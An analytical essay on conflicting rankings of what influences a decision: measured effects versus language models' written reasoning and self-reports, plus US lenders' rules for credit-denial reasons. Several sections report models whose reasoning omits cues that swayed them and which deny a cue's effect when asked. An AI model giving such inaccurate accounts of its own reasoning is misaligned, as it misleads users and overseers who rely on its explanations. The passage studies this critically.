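Unlike CAML, a language model can give reasons in its own words. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user can ask any of them afterwards what affected the answer. There are therefore three ways to rank the influences on an answer: measure how much the answer changes when a word or reasoning step is changed, read the ranking from the written reasoning, or ask the model.

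The three rankings can easily differ. Suppose a user asks a model to choose between the baby names Ava and Gary, in that order, and it chooses Ava. The rankings below are invented.

| Source of the ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one thing at a time and rerunning the model | Place in the list | Sound | Modernity |
| The written reasoning | Modernity | Sound | Not mentioned: place in the list |
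| The model's answer when asked | Sound | Modernity | Place in the list |

The second row may accurately summarize the text, and the third may accurately record the reply. They conflict with the first row only if someone reads them as rankings by effect, as most users would. In that case, the measurement can show that they are wrong.

A sentence in a model's written reasoning may describe an influence on the output and also influence that output itself, because the model produces each new word from everything before it, including its own reasoning.

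### Finding the words that matter

Jiang and colleagues, who used the example of "and" to show that a faithful ranking can be implausible, find influential words by deleting words. They call an earlier word a pivot if deleting it changes which next word is most probable and the change involves the word the model wrote.

For a whole response, they use the average log-probability of its tokens (words or parts of words). If L is this average with the full prompt and L₋ₖ is the average without prompt word k, the word's influence is |L₋ₖ − L|, the size of the change regardless of its sign. They examined words with an influence of at least 0.1, which means that deleting the word changes a typical token's probability by about 10% or more.

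Jiang and colleagues then asked the same model about each influential word. For a pivot, they asked whether the next word would change if the marked word were deleted. For a prompt word, they asked whether the response depended on the marked word. They tested two sizes each of the openly available models Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-3 on school maths problems (GSM8K), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and exam questions (MMLU).

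For pivots, the Qwen models answered no 31% to 80% of the time and the Gemma models 11% to 46%, depending on the model and the questions. For prompt words that affected the whole response, the models answered no 9% to 68% of the time. Larger models in the same family weren't consistently better at recognizing their own pivots.

The strongest influences were usually easier to recognize. For the smallest Qwen model on TruthfulQA, the share of "no" answers fell from 68% for words with an influence above 0.1 to 29% for words above 0.5, though only 17 words were above 0.5. But for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, the share rose slightly, from 38.5% to 44.2%.

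### What agreement between judges shows

To check whether these answers were specific to the model, Jiang and colleagues put the same question about GSM8K pivots to GPT-5.6, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and human annotators, again members of the research team. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.55 to 0.72.

| Pair of judges | Kappa, across the four models |
|---|---|
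| The model itself and GPT-5.6 | 0.58–0.66 |
| The model itself and Gemini | 0.55–0.63 |
| The model itself and the annotators | 0.57–0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 and Gemini | 0.68–0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 and the annotators | 0.61–0.67 |
| Gemini and the annotators | 0.60–0.66 |

Jiang and colleagues take this as support for using the model as its own judge, since the labels seem to capture a stable notion of dependence. But every word in the test was a pivot, meaning that deleting it had already changed the most probable next word, so the correct answer was always "yes". Kappa measures only whether the judges agree, so a high value can include cases where they agreed on the wrong answer, "no".

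The judges probably share a sense of which words ought to matter, which would explain why annotators also found most of the rejected pivots superfluous. It also suggests that the model answers by reading the text much as an outsider would. If the model had useful access to its own computation, its judgements should be right more often than the outsiders'. They agree with the outsiders slightly less than the outsiders agree with one another, but kappa alone can't show whether that difference made them more accurate.

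### Suppressing one influential word

Jiang and colleagues also tried to use the mismatch to improve answers. Their procedure ranks the prompt words by influence on the response, then asks the model whether the response depends on each word, starting with the most influential. It stops at the first word for which the model answers no. It then zeroes that word's stored key and value vectors, which the model uses to retrieve information about the word when processing later text, and generates the response again.

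On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 81.2%. Averaged over five sets of questions, accuracy rose by 3.9 percentage points for that model and by 1.1 to 1.5 points for the other three. The procedure found a word to suppress in 92% of GSM8K questions for the smallest Qwen model but in only 16% for Gemma-3-12B, so Gemma's accuracy had much less room to improve.

The choice of word makes a large difference, as the accuracy figures for GSM8K show.

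| Word suppressed in the prompt | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| Most influential word that the model calls inert | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Another inert word, picked at random | 75.6% | 87.0% |
| Least influential inert word | 74.5% | 86.1% |
| Most influential word that the model says it needs | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| Most influential word, without asking | 44.2% | 67.9% |

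A ranking by influence can be correct and still be a bad list of things to remove. The top word is often a number that the calculation needs, and removing it ruins the answer.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap between the second and last rows mainly to the model's judgement, but the figures aren't quite consistent with this. For each question, the model either calls the most influential word inert or says it needs it. Suppressing that word without asking the model should therefore give the same result as one of the other two settings. Qwen failed on 18.8% and 28.3% of the questions in those settings, so it should have failed on at most 47.1% when the word was suppressed without asking. It failed on 55.8%, so the settings must have drawn on different sets of words. The paper mentions a guard that protects numbers, which could account for the rest of the gap if it didn't apply to the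 last row.

The question put to the model was also leading, because it stated that numbers are almost always needed and that words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. The suppressed words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations, though negations are not obviously filler. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a neutral wording. Self-knowledge wasn't essential, because the smallest Qwen model did slightly better when GPT-5.6 or Gemini chose the word (82.7% and 83.0%).

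The gains are smaller when the models' responses include some randomness. Over five such runs on 300 GSM8K questions, the smallest Qwen model improved from 74.1% to 79.6%, but the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU fell by a point. Better accuracy shows that the suppressed words had influenced the answers, often for the worse, but as Jiang and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the words were irrelevant to the questions. The procedure also doesn't remove a word completely, because later parts of the prompt have already absorbed some information about it.

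### Ranking the steps of written reasoning

A chain of reasoning can run to thousands of words, so researchers often rank whole sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

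The oldest method interrupts the model before and after a sentence and makes it answer immediately each time. The sentence's score is the difference between the two sets of answers over 100 attempts. Resampling instead lets the model finish its reasoning. It generates 100 continuations from just before the sentence, so the model may write something else in its place. It then compares their final answers with those of continuations that keep the sentence.

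In this invented example, the two methods rank a plan and the calculation that carries it out in opposite orders. The figures are the chances of a correct answer at each point.

| Point in the reasoning | Forced to answer at once | Allowed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 5% | 40% |
| After the plan, before the calculation | 5% | 90% |
| After the calculation | 85% | 90% |

With forced answers, the plan adds nothing and the calculation adds 80 points. With resampling, the plan adds 50 points and the calculation adds nothing, because a model that has written the plan will almost always do the calculation anyway. Both sets of figures are correct, because forced answers show when the model has worked out enough to answer, while resampling shows which sentence made it likely to reach the answer.

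The experiment followed this pattern. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt, such as "Wait...", had the largest effect under resampling. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was initially heading towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In the thirteenth sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal first. Accuracy under resampling, which had been falling for several sentences, then rose sharply, but the forced answers did not reveal the importance of that sentence.

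Bogdan and colleagues prefer resampling, with good reason if the goal is to find where the reasoning changed direction. They keep only replacement sentences that differ enough in meaning from the original, because comparing it with a sentence that means the same reveals little. The question then becomes what would have happened if the model had written something different at that point, rather than if it had continued freely. When the model nearly always writes the same thing, few of the 100 continuations can pass this filter, so the score is based on little data.

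### How far the methods agree

Two further methods use the model's internal attention mechanism. One uses attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Some heads focus on a few earlier sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads. A sentence scores highly if these heads repeatedly attend to it. The other method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much this changes the word probabilities in each later sentence.

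| Comparison with resampling | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | 0.22 |
| Blocked attention, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Blocked attention, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

The first row compares scores for sentences, and the others compare scores for links between an earlier and a later sentence. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two methods with a correlation of 0.2 put about 57% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.34, they put about 62% in the same order.

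Bogdan and colleagues call the correlations for blocked attention substantial for two reasons. First, blocking attention isolates a sentence's direct effect on a later one, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences between them. Second, resampling is noisy. With 100 continuations on each side and a true success rate of 50%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The order of the many sentences with smaller effects would then depend mostly on chance, even if the methods agreed about the few that matter most.

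These are good reasons not to expect a high correlation, but a low correlation still isn't strong agreement. The methods agree better on types of sentence. Receiver heads and resampling both rank plans and expressions of doubt above calculations. Part of this agreement could come from position, since a sentence's place in the text affects its attention score, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. Blocking attention, like deleting words, also puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training. The evidence supports a claim such as "plans tend to matter more than calculations for the final answer", but not a complete ranking of 144 sentences.

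### Ranking internal components

An attribution graph applies the same idea inside the model. Its nodes are internal features that were active for one input, and the weight of an arrow is one feature's direct contribution to another. The features can be ranked by adding up each one's contributions along every path to the output.

A complete graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it by dropping the nodes and arrows with the smallest scores. Suppose five features contribute 1 each to an output score of 10, and 500 features contribute 0.01 each. A pruned graph with only the top five correctly ranks them above the rest, but it omits the features that contribute half of the score. If those 500 features all respond to the same fact, the pruned graph omits a fact that matters as much as the top five features combined.

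Pruning also removes backup features, which contribute to the output only when another feature is switched off. These score zero while the other feature is active, so the pruned graph can describe this output accurately and still mislead someone who wants to change it.

### Reading an order off the reasoning

Reading the reasoning takes much less work than any of these measurements, and another model can do it. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two numbers, baby names or fictional cities, using 50 wordings of the same question. They then gave the reasoning behind each choice to a second model, which listed every factor mentioned, in order of appearance, and separately listed the factors that the reasoning used for the final decision, in order of importance.

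The instructions for the second list allow only factors that describe the chosen option. If the model picks the smaller number, "smaller" may be on the list but "larger" may not, even if the reasoning treats size as a serious point against the choice. This is like sorting attribution scores after deleting every negative one. The second model must also rely only on the text, so a factor that the reasoning omits can't be on the list.

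Blumer and colleagues measured the models' preferences separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time, while the other four models did so only 51% to 57% of the time. Claude Haiku's next highest figure was 68%, for choosing names with more rare letters. An extracted list containing only reasons about the names themselves would therefore omit the largest measured influence on Claude Haiku.

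Other factors do seem to match the measurements. Sound, cultural associations and modernity often appeared in the reasoning about names, and the measurements show preferences for names that start with a vowel and for names common among babies born in 2020. But the extracted lists came from an older set of names than the measurements, so the match is only suggestive.

The measured ranking isn't unique either. Multiples of ten won between 37% and 52% of their comparisons with other numbers, depending on the model, which suggests that being a multiple of ten has little effect or slightly lowers a number's chance of winning. Blumer and colleagues also compared numbers that differed in one feature while the others stayed as constant as possible. In these pairs, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate by 31% to 35% relative to a baseline of 0.5. The results probably differ because multiples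 of ten tend to lack other features that raise the win rate. They are never prime, and their last digit adds nothing to the sum of their digits. The raw win rate measures how often multiples of ten win overall, while the matched pairs come closer to measuring the effect of the feature itself.

The wording of the question also changed the order. When asked which of two names it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the alphabetically first one. Other wordings with nearly the same meaning had no such effect. The factors extracted from the reasoning also varied with the wording, so a ranking averaged over all 50 questions may not describe any of them well.

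### When the reasoning leaves out a cue

A stronger test adds a known influence and checks whether the reasoning reflects its effect. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups of people to save. They asked each question without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. A typical cue was "I personally would prefer to save", followed by the name of one group. They also adapted two existing sets of questions, one on social bias (BBQ) and one on everyday dilemmas.

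Cues moved the rate of choosing an option by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 1 to 2.5 points when the researchers repeated the questions without a cue. In the life-saving task, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue.

Blandfort and colleagues used another model to sort the written reasoning by how it treated the cue. The cue's effect tended to be large when the reasoning included a plan to follow it, while the median effect was zero when the reasoning included a rejection of it. The reasoning was therefore informative about average effects but much less informative about individual comparisons. Some cues had very strong measured effects even though they were never mentioned in the reasoning.

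Part of that spread is noise. Each comparison had about eight responses with the cue and eight without. If the true rate was 50% in both groups, the difference would have a standard error of 25 percentage points, so a cue with no effect could easily appear to have a large one. The result is a good reason not to trust the reasoning in a single case, but it can't show how often the reasoning was wrong.

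Sometimes the reasoning contradicts the choice. Blandfort and colleagues looked at cases without a cue in which a model with reasoning saved the smaller group. In 11.4% of them, the model gave saving more lives as its main reason. Nearly all of these contradictions came from DeepSeek V3.2, which seemed to mix up the two options. No ranking of the stated reasons could explain those choices.

Having a model write out its reasoning can also change which influences matter. Blandfort and colleagues report the average size, in log-odds, of each cue's effect on GPT-5.2 in the life-saving task, both with reasoning off and with reasoning set to low.

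| Cue | Reasoning off | Reasoning low |
|---|---|---|
| User's preference | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Survey result | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Three biased examples | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| "A helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would..." | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Hearsay | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Role-play as a group member | 0.18 | 0.48 |

The Spearman correlation between the orders with reasoning off and on is only 0.14. When reasoning is turned on, role-play moves from last to second, and the biased examples move from third to first. In their reasoning, several models treated such examples as evidence of a hidden rule that they should follow. Each order can be faithful to the model in its own setting, so an order measured with reasoning off may not hold with reasoning on.

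### Asking the model afterwards

Blandfort and colleagues also asked two models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, directly about influences on their choices, with reasoning off. After each choice, they asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence its decision and, if so, whether it had affected the choice. Another model sorted the replies.

In conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, 78% of the replies identified the cue and denied that it had any effect. In one reply, GPT-5.2 named a cue in favour of elderly people and stated that it had chosen the other group only because that saved more lives. GPT-5.2 wrote 5,100 of the 5,200 replies, so the 78% almost entirely reflects that model. Of the 100 replies from DeepSeek, 92% acknowledged an effect.

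Blandfort and colleagues describe this as an inconsistency between what the model states and what its choices reveal. But the significant effect was measured across a group of choices, and each reply concerns only one of them. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to save old people 42% of the time without a cue and 26% of the time when the user preferred to save them. The cue must have changed at least 16 choices in every 100, but the other 84 might have been the same without it. A model could correctly deny an effect in all 84 of those cases, so a denial rate of 78% doesn't prove that most of the denials were false.

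On the questions about social bias, GPT-5.2 acknowledged an effect in 79% of replies when the cue had worked as intended, but in only 25% when it had backfired. In the life-saving task, the figures were 31% and 17%. An outsider who saw only the prompt and the choice would make the same distinction, because a choice looks influenced by the cue only when it matches the cue. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that a model's judgements about its own words resembled those of other readers. The replies may still contain some information about the model's computation, and DeepSeek's replies followed a different pattern when the cue backfired.

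Yes-or-no questions also can't produce a full ranking. They sort influences into those the model acknowledges and those it doesn't, which is a partial order with only two levels. A user who wants a finer ranking could ask the model to put a number on each factor, then compare the numbers with measured effects. These effects can be measured for simple choices. Blumer and colleagues fitted a regression to the models' ordinary choices, and its predictions for the matched pairs correlated with the actual results at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names.

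## How practitioners and lenders choose among rankings

Data scientists with two conflicting rankings usually have to act on one of them, and they mostly choose by habit or intuition. A lender who turns someone down has to send that person a single list of reasons. Lenders in the United States must follow a regulation, but it lets them choose between methods that can give different reasons for the same denial.

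### How data scientists choose

Krishna and colleagues interviewed the 25 data scientists for 30 minutes each and used their ideas of disagreement to shape the study's measures. The interviewees worked at three technology and finance companies, had at least a year of experience, and used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, 21 had often found that the methods disagreed in some way, and 24 thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared.

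One interviewee had seen two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards denial and one in which it counted against denial. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction under the first explanation but not the second, so whether the model looked sound would have depended on the explanation method.

To find out how people resolve such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study, also with 25 participants. Thirteen came from universities and 12 from companies, and 12 of the 25 had also been in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of predictions by the COMPAS neural network, which showed the scores of all seven features as bars. The researchers had picked cases where the two methods conflicted strongly, and they asked participants to assume that the model had correctly rated the defendant as high risk. Participants who thought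 a pair did not fully agree then chose the explanation they would rely on, or answered "it depends".

Participants answered "it depends" 38% of the time and chose one of the two methods on the screen the other 62%. If all six methods appeared equally often, participants chose the average method about 31% of the time when it was shown, compared with 66.7% for KernelSHAP and 7.0% for Gradient×Input.

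Participants' most common reason for choosing an explanation (33%) was that its method was better in general, for example because it had stronger theory behind it or a more recent paper. Almost as often (32%), they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. In another 23% of the reasons, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. People who chose KernelSHAP often cited its suitability for tables (36%) or their familiarity with it (25%).

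Familiarity and intuition are not evidence that a ranking is faithful to this network. A method's theory can be a good reason to choose it only if its axioms fit the question, and the study didn't tell participants what they would use the explanation for, so "it depends" was often the most defensible answer. One participant gave this reason, saying that the choice depends on whether one wants to compare with a baseline person or describe the model's behaviour close to the input. Others who answered "it depends" wanted more information or an expert's opinion, or would have combined the two explanations.

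Krishna and colleagues ended their study by asking participants about their everyday work. Of the 19 respondents who used explanation methods, 14 had seen the methods disagree. Seven of them resolved disagreements with a personal rule, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to resolve them, and two used a measure of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues emphasize the first two groups, which together make up 12 of the 14 people, or 86%.

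Even if those 14 people were a random sample, 12 out of 14 would be compatible with a true share of about 60% to 96%. For the 84% in the interviews, the range would be about 65% to 94%. The researchers recruited through mailing lists for people interested in explanation methods, which is a larger problem that these ranges don't account for. Someone who runs several methods on every prediction is more likely to notice a conflict than someone who runs only SHAP. Of the five people in the online study who hadn't encountered disagreements, three said they hadn't really paid attention to the issue.

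The two studies also share 12 participants, so they don't confirm each other independently. The differences between subgroups are even weaker evidence. People from companies chose SHAP in 80% of the disagreements involving it and people from universities in 60%, but the groups had only 12 and 13 members. The figures are good evidence that specialists run into conflicting rankings and that many have no principled way to choose. They can't show how often people chose the wrong ranking, because the study had no correct answer to check their choices against.

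### Two accepted ways to pick the reasons for a denial

A US lender who denies credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. This duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Regulation B implements. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, gives its official interpretation of the part about notices in *Comment for 1002.9*.

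The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. If the true reason was the age of the applicant's car, the lender must name it even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. The CFPB therefore requires faithfulness when it conflicts with plausibility.

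A credit scoring system traditionally awards points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a minimum passing score. The CFPB gives two example methods for choosing which factors to name. One selects the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average among applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the minimum. The other uses the average among all applicants instead. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

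The two comparisons can name different reasons. In this made-up scorecard, the minimum passing score is 200 and the applicant has 170.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall, just passed | Shortfall, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 50 | 60 | 75 | 10 | 25 |
| Card balances | 40 | 58 | 55 | 18 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 35 | 49 | 47 | 14 | 12 |
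| Recent inquiries | 45 | 35 | 38 | −10 | −7 |
| Total | 170 | 202 | 215 | 32 | 45 |

If the lender gives two reasons, it cites card balances and length of residence when it compares the applicant with people who just passed, but payment record and card balances when it compares the applicant with all applicants. In this example, people who just pass tend to have weak payment records and make up for them elsewhere, so the applicant's payment record doesn't stand out among them.

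The two lists conflict only because they use different reference inputs. Points on a scorecard add up, so remove-one, add-one and the Shapley value all give the shortfalls in the table. Both lists are accurate, but one compares the applicant with people who only just got credit and the other with the typical applicant. The lender need not say in the letter which comparison it used, so the applicant may not know.

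If a lender gives three reasons, the two comparisons nearly agree, because both produce payment record, card balances and length of residence. Only the order differs, and the CFPB's comments don't require any particular order.

The CFPB accepts both methods, which makes both lawful but not necessarily equally informative. Accepting both also fits awkwardly with the CFPB's rule that a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The two-reason notice from the comparison with applicants who just passed leaves out the payment record, which the comparison with all applicants ranks first. The two rules are consistent if a factor can be a principal reason only relative to a chosen comparison. A lender who doubts that reading can avoid the problem by listing all three factors.

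In other cases the CFPB gives the lender no choice. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic denial, the lender must disclose that fact. If an applicant passes the scorecard but an employee reviews the application and rejects it, the disclosed reasons must come from that review, even if the scorecard used the same factors.

An applicant may also receive two lists about one application. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in the denial to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score rather than the decision, and the CFPB doesn't accept them as a substitute for the reasons for the denial, so the lender has to provide both lists.

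### The duty after the changes of 2025 and 2026

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies to decisions made with complex algorithms. A later circular added that lenders using such algorithms can't tick reasons on the CFPB's sample forms unless those reasons specifically and accurately describe why they denied the application. Shanklin and colleagues note that the agency withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance.

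The CFPB published a final rule changing Regulation B on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Under the new rule, ECOA doesn't make lenders liable for disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a policy that is neutral on its face. The Government Accountability Office's review, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), lists two other subjects of the rule, discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs.

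Shanklin and colleagues point out that the rule kept the notice duty and the ban on disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The CFPB's interpretation also still includes the two example methods. Lenders therefore still owe applicants accurate reasons, but they no longer have the guidance that explained what this means for complex models.

That guidance would be useful because the CFPB's examples assume that each factor has its own points. In a neural network with interactions, a factor such as "card balances" has no separate points until someone chooses a rule for dividing the joint effects. Comparing an applicant with those who just passed can then give different reasons under different rules, and it is unclear which of these results another method has to resemble.

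European law takes a different approach. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a person's right under data protection law to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court held that the company must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result may be. Such an explanation is closer to the sets of changes that Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose than to a ranking. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but it doesn't prescribe a method for ranking those elements.

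### A Shapley-based procedure for lenders

Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a way to choose the reasons when the model isn't a simple scorecard, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that the lender can name in a letter. For example, several measures of credit history may form one factor.
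2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Use Baseline Shapley to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and this profile among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Nair and colleagues discuss several reference profiles, but their illustration uses one at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. Suppose this profile earns 90 points for payment record, 70 for card balances, 68 for length of residence and 50 for inquiries on the made-up scorecard. The applicant then falls short by 40, 30, 33 and 5 points. A two-reason notice would therefore name payment record and length of residence, a pair that neither of the CFPB's example methods gives.

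Shanklin and colleagues ask which of the procedure's choices can be justified by the purposes of the notice. The notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see where the application fell short. Both aims favour a reference close to the line between approval and denial over a profile that passes easily. The procedure allows this, since one of the references Nair and colleagues discuss is the point on that line closest to the applicant. The just-passed comparison also uses a reference close to the line.

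This is a good argument for the reference that Shanklin and colleagues favour, but the regulation only permits lenders to use it and doesn't require them to. The CFPB also accepts a comparison with all applicants, whose average isn't tied to the passing score.

They find less support for the way the procedure treats interactions. Shapley values avoid counting a joint effect twice, which matters if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. But a notice doesn't list shares, and the rules don't define principal reasons this way. The notice is also supposed to help applicants find errors, and a Shapley ranking can leave those errors off the list.

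To make the choice explicit, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite the procedure as a test of whole notices. For every possible group of factors, the test replaces the group with its reference values and records how far the log-odds fall and what fraction of the factors named in the notice belong to the group. A group of d factors out of m gets a weight proportional to 1/[C(m, d) × d × (m − d)], where C(m, d) is the number of groups of that size. Among notices of a given length, the procedure picks the one with the highest weighted correlation between the two numbers recorded.

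In the credit example, short history and high utilization add 4 only when both are present, delinquency adds 3, and inquiries add 2.5. The comparison below covers three possible notices that each give two reasons.

| Factors named | Correlation | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| History and delinquency | 0.60 | 7 |
| History and utilization | 0.43 | 4 |

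The Shapley-based procedure picks delinquency and inquiries. Remove-one scores history and utilization highest, but correcting that pair helps least, because correcting either one removes the whole penalty they share. The most helpful pair is delinquency with either history or utilization, and neither method is guaranteed to pick it. The factors that rank highest individually don't always make the best pair, so replacing the Shapley value with another way of scoring factors individually may not fix the notice.

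The first step of the procedure may matter as much as the Shapley value. If the lender groups history and utilization into one factor, that factor gets the whole 4 and ranks first, with delinquency second. The notice then covers the most helpful corrections, and no joint effect is left to divide. But the reason is vaguer, so an applicant with a clerical error in the utilization figure would have to work out which part of the factor to check.

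Lenders can also buy other tools that generate these notices. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the research organization FinRegLab and colleagues tested such tools using different criteria for judging the reasons they disclose. A lender therefore has to decide what makes a reason good before it can compare the tools.

### Choosing the convenient ranking

Congress intended the notices partly to discourage discrimination, reasoning that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. This works only if lenders can't choose an explanation that merely looks harmless. Shanklin and colleagues cite Bordt and colleagues (2022) for the concern that the ambiguity of explanation methods lets a provider select explanations that are hard to contest.

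On the made-up scorecard, a lender who gives two reasons can leave any one of the three weak factors out of the letter by changing the comparison.

| Comparison | Reasons named | Weak factor left out |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | Card balances, length of residence | Payment record |
| All applicants | Payment record, card balances | Length of residence |
| 75th percentile on every factor | Payment record, length of residence | Card balances |

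Suppose recent immigrants often lose points for length of residence, and the lender would rather not discuss it. The lender can keep length of residence out of this letter by comparing the applicant with all applicants, a comparison the CFPB accepts. The reasons in the letter are all accurate, so an applicant who checks them will find nothing wrong.

People can make a choice like this without bad intent. Many participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues kept the explanation that matched their intuition. A data scientist who does this will tend to discard the rankings that would have revealed something unexpected about the model.

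If lenders had to disclose their method, applicants would know how to read the reasons in their letters, for example as a comparison with people who just passed. An auditor with access to the model could also recompute the list of reasons. If lenders also had to commit to a method in advance, they couldn't switch methods from one applicant to the next. The disclosure would have to cover the reference profile, the grouping of features, the output and the scoring rule, since changing any of these can change the reasons.

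Even with disclosure, a lender could commit to whichever method most often hides an awkward factor. Applicants wouldn't see the factor omitted from the letter, and few can apply another method to the model. Disclosure also wouldn't expose a model trained to fool the chosen method, as Slack and colleagues' models fooled LIME and SHAP.

A lender could give up some of this freedom, with little downside, by naming the top two factors from each of the CFPB's two comparisons. This gives at most four reasons, which is within the number the CFPB considers helpful. On the made-up scorecard, the method gives three reasons, which are payment record, card balances and length of residence. For a model with interactions, the lender would still have to choose how to divide the joint effects before making either comparison.
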